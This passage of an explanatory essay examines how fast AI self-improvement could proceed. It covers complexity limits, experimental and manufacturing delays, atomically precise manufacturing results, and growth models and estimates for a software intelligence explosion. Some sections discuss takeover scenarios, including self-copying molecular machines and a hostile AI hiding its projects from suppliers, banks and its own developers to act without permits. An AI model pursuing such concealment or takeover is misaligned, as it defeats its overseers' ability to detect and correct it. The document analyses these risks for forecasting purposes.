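Some critics have concluded from this sort of mathematics that an AI can't get far ahead of people. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern reconstructs their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Most important tasks become drastically harder as they get larger, so the best AI can solve only slightly larger versions of them than people can. The rewards for doing so are also only slightly larger, so they make little difference to the world.

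Gwern disputes almost every step. The mathematical results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 places that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An AI can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows barcodes on the floor. On chaos, Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Control doesn't always require prediction, since a thermostat can keep a house warm without forecasting the weather.

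A competitor with faster hardware, or far more of it, may also get much further than a rival before the same mathematical barrier stops them both. A small advantage can matter a lot when it applies many times. By Gwern's calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram gives a more general reason for optimism about prediction. He argues that even systems whose behavior nobody can calculate without simulating every step always contain "pockets" of simpler behavior. Brains and science both rely on finding these pockets.

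Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows, at most, that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". That seems right, and it rebuts the idea that complexity severely limits what AI can do. But any particular problem may still lack a good shortcut, and where the approximations aren't accurate enough, somebody has to do the experiment. An 8% error hardly matters if a researcher is using the calculation to decide which of a thousand materials to test first, but it could ruin a plan for a molecular machine that has to work on the first attempt.

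### Experiments that take their own time

Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human trials often take years. Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. Amodei, a former biologist, thinks no amount of intelligence could shorten these delays below some minimum. He still expects the country of geniuses to produce 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in five to ten years, but he is "very skeptical" that it could fit 100 years of progress into one.

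He bases the tenfold speedup on how biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. These discoveries are usually new tools, such as CRISPR or better microscopes. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long random searches. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and many don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

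This is reasonable evidence that biology needs more good ideas, but it doesn't give a number. The same scientists may make repeated discoveries partly because an early success brings them money, equipment and students. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess. One could also object that he hasn't proved the remaining delays can't be shortened, since nobody has ever had millions of brilliant researchers try.

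A superhuman AI might shorten clinical trials by designing better drugs. Trials take a long time partly because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need about four times as many patients to detect a benefit half as large. A small trial would be enough to show that a drug cured nearly everyone. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

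Even a perfect drug can take years to test. Amodei notes that if an AI invented a treatment that doubled the human lifespan, we might not know for certain within five to ten years that it had worked. Researchers would have to rely on faster measures of aging, such as changes in the blood, after first showing that those measures predict how long people live.

### Factories and supply chains

Turning research into physical technology also takes time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such an explosion is a serious possibility. But they accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress in general, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialized materials and comply with regulations. Improvements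 in computer hardware, for example, usually depend on years of construction and manufacturing.

These delays can leave defenders worse off than attackers. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them, and give them to patients one at a time.

An AI could start with existing factories by placing orders, rewriting the software that runs the machines, and sending instructions to the staff. But those factories are already making other things, and many can't make anything very different without new equipment. If the AI needed a thousand times as much capacity, it would have to build most of that capacity itself.

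How long that would take depends on how quickly factories can make more factories. If an automated industrial complex and each of its copies could build another copy in a year, total capacity would double every year and grow about a thousandfold in ten years. If copying took a month, the same growth would take ten months. Bacteria in good conditions copy themselves in about 20 minutes, so they could grow a thousandfold in less than four hours. This is why self-copying molecular machines feature so prominently in scenarios of sudden takeover. They would let an AI do without most of the world's supply chains.

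### Building with single atoms

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that tiny machines could build products by placing molecules precisely. Yudkowsky's version in *AGI Ruin* involves "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase he seems to have invented. Diamondoids are molecules whose carbon atoms form rigid cages like those in diamond.

The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that such machines could work. According to the essay *Mechanosynthesis*, both sides in the resulting debate accepted that molecular manufacturing would require many different reactions and a lot of automation. They disagreed about whether physics and chemistry allow anyone to control reactions reliably by moving molecules into position, without the water and enzymes that living cells use.

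In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to find out, and its plan called for commercial nanofactories by 2030. The project produced theoretical papers about how to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Its only experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that the researchers couldn't have told whether an atom had gone where they intended. The group switched to silicon, and by the early 2010s the project seems to have ended without placing any carbon.

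In 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, succeeded in placing carbon atoms on silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Freitas and Merkle, describes the method. Molecules that each carry a pair of carbon atoms stand upright on a silicon surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The researchers move a flat silicon chip toward one of the molecules until the carbon bonds to the chip, and then pull the chip away. If the bond between the pair and the molecule breaks, the pair stays on the chip.

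This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers wrote an X with nine pairs of carbon atoms and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair to one already in place. The hardest step they tested repeatedly worked 84% of the time.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), shows how much of this came from trial and error. On bare silicon, the same kind of molecule left its carbon behind only 54% of the time, and the team rarely managed more than about five steps in a row. Covering the silicon with hydrogen and then clearing two bonding sites raised the rate to 93%. To remove silicon atoms instead, the team changed one atom in the molecule's core and shortened its legs. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero.

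Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of the two competing bonds in simplified molecules and found that the bond that had to break was about 1% stronger. In the laboratory, however, that bond nearly always broke first. A more detailed simulation did reproduce the transfer, but a designer who relied on the simple calculation could easily have rejected a method that works.

These experiments support Drexler on the disputed physics, at least for a few reactions on a very cold, clean surface. They also refute the claim that placing even one pair of carbon atoms is too hard. But they are still a very long way from a self-copying machine. At 93% success per step, with no way to correct mistakes, the chance of completing nine steps without an error is about a half, and the chance of completing 100 is about one in 1,400. A bacterium contains something like 100 billion atoms, which would take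 about 3,000 years to assemble at one atom a second. Better tools will raise the success rate, many tools could work at once, and Blue and colleagues have already removed some stray atoms as a simple form of error correction. But someone still has to develop all of this, and so far that has required custom-built equipment and hundreds of attempts.

Defenders of the scenario reply that self-copying molecular machines can exist, because every living cell is one. They add that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on diamond, which he offered only as an example of what an AI might do. Both points are fair. But cells show only that physics allows such machines, not that anyone could design a new kind without long experimentation. And if the advocates' clearest example looks much slower than they supposed, that should reduce confidence in the general claim at least a little.

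### People and law

Some obstacles come from human choices. Amodei mentions the legal requirements for clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the behavior of governments. He says regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of technologies that work well, such as nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

These obstacles can shrink quickly if enough people want them to, as the COVID vaccines showed. An AI could also help design better trials, or persuade a government to allow them. But Amodei assumes an AI that wants to obey the law and avoid harming people, and one that didn't care about either could act without permits.

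Breaking the law would also cause delays. A hostile AI couldn't openly recruit 30,000 patients for a trial, or order an unusual chip factory without attracting questions. It would have to hide what it was doing from suppliers, banks and its own developers, or use few enough people and machines that nobody noticed, and the largest projects would be the hardest to hide. An AI with the public support of a powerful government or company could work openly and on a large scale, so human constraints are a weak protection against an AI that people trust.

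### Which delays could intelligence shorten?

Better planning can remove a lot of waiting. Suppose the seven years of waiting in the invented project are for seven year-long tests to find the one compound out of 128 that works. Each test mixes half of the remaining compounds and shows whether the mixture works, so seven tests in a row reduce 128 compounds to one. A cleverer researcher would number the compounds in binary, with seven digits each, and run all seven tests at once. One test would mix every compound with a 1 as its first digit, another would mix every compound with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. After one year instead of seven, the results would give all seven digits of the working compound's number. Combined with much faster thinking, this would make the project ten times as fast.

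The trick works only if the researcher can list the compounds in advance and mixing them doesn't spoil the test. It fails when each experiment needs something the previous one produced. For example, a biologist who wants to study a mouse's grandchildren has to wait for its children to grow up.

Simulation can replace some experiments. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that would otherwise take a long time to determine in a laboratory. But its developers trained it on many shapes that laboratories had already measured, and biology has few datasets as large and reliable. Amodei hopes that AI will develop better ways to test treatments on cells or in simulations, so that fewer fail in people. Researchers would have to check those methods against human results before relying on them, so the first few projects would be slower than later ones.

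Running many projects in parallel is easier, provided there are enough laboratories. It greatly increases the number of results, but it doesn't produce the first one any sooner. If a thousand projects each take seven years, all thousand results arrive in the seventh year. That might be enough for Amodei's decade of rapid medical progress, but it wouldn't help an AI that needed one particular new technology within a week.

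An AI could also direct people and machines that are already in place, which would help most before it had built anything of its own. Laboratories could run all night, and a technician who follows good instructions might avoid months of mistakes, but the cells used in experiments would not grow any faster.

Very few of the delays in this process come directly from the laws of physics. Nothing travels faster than light, but a signal can go around the Earth in less than a seventh of a second. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, but today's chips use far more than that. These limits are absolute, but they would allow an AI to become much more powerful than anything that exists now. No law of nature sets the length of a clinical trial or the time it takes to build a chip factory. Cell growth lies in between. Intelligence alone can't make a human cell divide in a second,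 but a biologist can sometimes use a faster-growing organism or find an earlier sign of the outcome.

Amodei therefore expects the other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, and then less and less as the AI finds ways around them. A takeoff lasting minutes to days would leave almost no time to find such workarounds, so the AI would have to rely on what it could do with existing equipment. Amodei thinks AI will probably also help build more powerful AI, but he expects this to affect the wider world less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would increasingly limit the speed of change.

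## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Self-improvement speeds up if the AI research workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. If the difficulty grows faster, progress eventually fades, although it can be very quick at first. Economists have an equation that relates these two rates, and most recent forecasts of a software intelligence explosion rely on some version of it. In such an explosion, AI does the research and the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

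### Two imaginary laboratories

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example of self-improvement in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A laboratory has enough hardware to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

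Suppose each doubling of the workforce requires three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before.

In another laboratory, each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

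Research gets harder in both laboratories. The dividing line is a factor of two, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers.

### The growth equation

The general version has two quantities. *A* is the quality of the software, such as how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. *E* is research labor, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. Chan and colleagues use a standard form from the economics of innovation:

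dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, or how fast the software improves in percentage terms, and makes the equation easier to read:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

- **λ (lambda)** measures how much extra labor helps. Doubling the labor multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
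- **β (beta)** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β if the labor stays the same. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast after each doubling. Economists call this "fishing out".

When people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation makes *E* depend on *A*. If better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, twice as many can run on the same hardware. If it instead makes each AI researcher more capable, Chan and colleagues assume the gain is equivalent to a proportional increase in their number, though they admit this is questionable.

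In both cases *E* is proportional to *A*, so we can replace *E* with *A* in the equation. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β). Better software therefore raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if β is larger.

Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. It has three regimes:

- **r above 1:** each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates.
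- **r equal to 1:** each doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- **r below 1:** each doubling takes longer than the last. The software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

One can also think of r as the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. It is about 0.6 in the first imaginary laboratory and 1.7 in the second.

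### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long.

Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of AI training. The next few doublings take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine. Those nine doublings take about 17 months in total. By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

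The result is very sensitive to r. The table keeps β at 1.01 and changes λ to give three values of r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | 4.5, 5.2, 6.0, 6.8, 7.9 | 6.3 years | 0.3 times today's |
| 1 | 100% | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 3.4 years | Same as today's |
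| 1.39 | 76% | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.4 years | 11 times today's |

The 17-month estimate also depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio r. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the difference between them would shrink to about 0.2 and the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That could happen only if the extra researchers made their colleagues more productive. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues averaged to get λ and β, call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio is more reliable than either number alone.

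On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. Elsewhere in the paper, Chan and colleagues estimate how large the jump in labor could be. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In tests where AI agents worked on research tasks for up to eight hours, each used about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the two gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models do.

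The starting pace can matter as much as r. Eth and Davidson consider a case where software is already doubling every month when AI takes over. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but the software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r before research is fully automated, because λ and β also describe research by people. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate for years, the growth in research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, and r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues use the same relationship in their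 calibration.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, showed that computer hardware, farming and drug development took more and more research to sustain the same rate of improvement. For computer chips, the effort needed rose eighteenfold in about four decades. Thorstad used this figure against Bostrom's model.

Those numbers imply a high r, even though they sound discouraging for an intelligence explosion. An eighteenfold increase is about four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times over the same period, so r was about 5. Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Chip progress didn't explode, because chips weren't doing the research and the number of researchers grew only as fast as companies hired them.

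Ho and Whitfill estimated r for AI software in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. They measured software quality by training efficiency and used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labor. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

The highest estimate was for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields ran from 0.7 to 2.1 and from 0.4 to 2.7, so they are consistent with both a clear fade and a dramatic explosion. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality, not a year-by-year record, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

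Counting papers is also a crude way to measure labor. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. Adding all computer vision papers would include much irrelevant work. The error affects r only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the counted research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, in which case including it would raise r.

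Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring the inputs at OpenAI directly. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. With computing power given two-thirds of the weight, these figures put r at about 0.96. So two reasonable measures of research effort for the same technology give estimates on opposite sides of 1. If computing power for experiments also stopped growing, then under Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumption all their estimates would fall to a third of their current values, which would put every one below 1.

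### Reasons for a lower or higher value

The historical data come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it uses little. Researchers with a fixed stock of hardware would find fewer such ideas. Eth and Davidson add that each larger generation of hardware may have given researchers a new set of easy ideas to find.

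But training efficiency leaves out much of what makes AI better. Developers also improve a model after its main training run by training it further on particular skills or giving it better tools. And greater ability may be worth more than an equal increase in the number of researchers, since a large group of mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has.

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to quantify these effects in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step.

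| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to develop algorithms for | 1.7 |
| By 2030, software is closer to its limits | 1.2 |

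The final value is close to the first, but only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Several of these adjustments are little more than informed guesses. For the first, toy experiments with AI suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, seems appropriately wide. Their 1.2 isn't directly comparable with Ho and Whitfill's 1.2, because Davidson and Houlden had already reduced theirs to allow for fixed computing power.

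### More copies and better ones

The standard model measures research labor as a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

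Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, therefore splits *A* into two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research an AI does with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion.

Improving efficiency alone isn't enough, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. By Tadepalli's formula, if AI can do half of the tasks, total research output can never exceed about six times what people produce alone, no matter how many copies of the AI are running. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370 times. Improving capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed number of copies has to be spread over more and more tasks.

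Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, an explosion followed 49% of the time. The simulations also show that measuring the rate of efficiency progress would help most in predicting the outcome. An explosion never happened when that rate was in the slowest fifth of its range, but happened 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

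This model has an advantage over the simpler one because it doesn't require AI ever to automate research completely. People would do a shrinking share of the tasks, and the outcome depends on whether that share shrinks fast enough. But Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not the computing power they would need for experiments and for training their successors.

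### Three years of progress in one

An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it could accelerate slightly and soon stop. Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress a software intelligence explosion would produce. They supposed that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at a company, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labor by 900.

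They estimated that software progress would immediately become about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. The speedup is much smaller than 900 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and because they still need computing power for experiments. The estimate drew on several sources, including a survey of just five AI researchers, whose answers for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times.

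Progress then speeds up or slows down according to r, which falls as software approaches a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can do all the research. They assumed that training this AI would take 10^28 calculations, compared with perhaps 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. That leaves four factors of ten before training is as efficient as human learning. They allowed another four to ten beyond that, partly because people have short lives and spend little of them studying anything relevant to AI research. They call this the largest remaining uncertainty.

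| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, including progress from more computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of the total, so the explosion has to produce six years of software progress to equal three years of total progress.

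In their central case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. If software progress became eight times as fast and never accelerated again, a year would bring eight years of software progress at the old pace, or four years of total progress. Acceleration adds fairly little because each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, and r falls to 1 once the software has covered a sixth of the distance to its ceiling. If r were slightly below 1, there would be no explosion in the technical sense, but AI might still make several years of progress in one year.

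Forethought's forecast also assumes that people never pause the process to check whether the new systems are safe or understand what they do. Even so, Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in a year without some radically new approach to AI. If three years of progress in one took AI from human level to far beyond it, that would be a fast takeoff as many people now use the term, though far slower than Bostrom's minutes to days.

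### Where the infinity comes from

If the doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation kept getting shorter forever, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite. Neither they nor anyone else whose forecast appears here believes this will happen. Hardware can only run so fast, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches its limits.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) found a second reason, which would apply even if software could improve without limit. The equation treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. But real gains arrive in rounds, because somebody has to develop, train and start using a better AI before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

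For example, suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and grows at a monthly rate equal to the square of its current level. If the improvement is continuous, ability becomes infinite after exactly one month. If the improvement arrives once a month, ability is always finite, though it reaches 2 after the first month, 6 after the second, 42 after the third and about 10 trillion after the sixth.

Ord proves that ability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds of self-improvement happen before that date. The length of the rounds must therefore shrink toward zero, quickly enough that their total length is finite. The gains can then be small. An AI that gained one point per round would reach infinity in two months if the rounds lasted one month, then half a month, then a quarter, and so on. The doubling times in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument shrink in this way, and Ord traces the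 idea to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

Generation times probably can't get close to zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but if the model itself doesn't change, those improvements soon run out. Training a new model takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times, but each would eventually reach a minimum.

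Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. Growth would accelerate while AI was shortening the rounds of self-improvement, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. The standard equation might describe the first phase well but be wrong about the later ones.

Ord's result also makes an explosion harder to recognize from data. If a measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equation would suggest it was heading for infinity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would improve about 300-fold in the first year and never become infinite. An estimate of r applies only to the range where it was measured, and r could rise or fall later.

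Some measures could become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If engineers track the average time between a system's mistakes, that time becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on the tasks they test. Ord points out that the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, is such a measure.

Ord emphasizes that none of this makes self-improvement slow or safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the speedup never grew, the world would still get a decade's worth of progress every year.

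### How many researchers can work at once?

The standard equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast. At that rate, a doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take about 12 seconds, too short to run most experiments.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of speeding up production at a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

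Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. They include anything that helps researchers divide up work, share results and avoid repeating each other's experiments. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. When AI takes over research, there are three possible outcomes:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds.
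- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than AI software, an explosion happens later than the standard equation predicts.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. This weakens Chan and colleagues' argument, which is based on Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Those estimates come from a period when the number of researchers was growing much more slowly than it would after automation.

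AIs that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything existing copies have learned, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of the same model tend to share its blind spots, so a million of them may pursue fewer different ideas than a million people would.

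Researchers have barely studied how quickly this limit could rise. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much larger it can get with better coordination.

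## Could compute, data or waiting time stop the acceleration?

A shortage of computing power for experiments might stop a software intelligence explosion, but the main attempt to find out gave two opposite answers. Limited data and long training runs look more likely to slow an explosion than prevent it. The standard growth equation leaves out all these limits because its only input is research labor.

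### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists call two inputs substitutes, like butter and margarine, if more of one can make up for less of the other. Complements, like Amodei's pilots and planes, are of little use without each other.

AI research needs both thinking and experiments. A laboratory might have enough hardware to test 100 ideas a month. If one idea in 20 works, it finds five improvements a month. If its researchers choose more carefully and one idea in five works, they find 20. Finding 20 at the old success rate would have taken 400 tests, so better thinking has replaced 300 of them. But even researchers who never tested a bad idea couldn't find more than 100 improvements a month, unless they also invented tests that need less hardware.

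AI systems that do research also need computing power to run, so with a fixed stock of chips, each one added leaves less for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Economists measure how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Here, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions.

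In the table, research labor grows 900-fold, as in Forethought's scenario, while compute stays fixed. I assume that the two matter equally at the start.

| σ | Total research effort | Most that unlimited labor could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 30 | No limit |
| 2.58 | × 300 | No limit |

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected or estimated each company's headcount, wages, chip rental prices and research compute, which gave them 27 observations, one per company per year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could look at how far the companies shifted toward compute.

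Their first estimate of σ uses raw compute and comes to 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models and comes to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

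An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose raw compute becomes ten times cheaper per calculation, but the largest models need 100 times as many calculations, so an experiment on a full-sized model costs ten times more. Meanwhile, companies spend a growing share of their research budget on compute. If raw compute is what matters, they are switching to something that has become cheaper, as people do with substitutes, but if full-sized experiments are what matters, they are paying more and more for something they can't do without.

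The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-sized result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that the bottleneck remains if that ratio stays fixed. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

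If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if past discoveries speed up new ones so much that a fixed group of human researchers could cause one by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

I wouldn't rely on either estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year suggests a higher ratio. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also makes the number of full-sized experiments the same for every company and year, and it puts the same training figures on both sides of the second calculation. That probably helps explain why the second calculation appears to fit the data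 so well.

The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

### Algorithms that need large scale

The history of algorithms offers better evidence on whether small tests are enough. One widely used estimate is that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To investigate where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models, removed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute, and all of them together made training less than ten times more efficient.

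They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, the gap grows to about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale.

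Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total gain, and these two changes supplied 88% of the doublings in that gain. For someone training with very little compute, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than hardware improved in a decade. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from these two changes, whose benefits grew as companies used more compute.

If compute stopped growing, companies would keep the gains they already had, but those gains would no longer increase automatically. New ideas of this kind would also be harder to spot, because an algorithm that is excellent at full size may look mediocre in a small test. That supports Whitfill and Wu's second version. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thousands of times fewer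 than large models have. A well-planned series of small tests can evidently reveal some of what happens at large scale.

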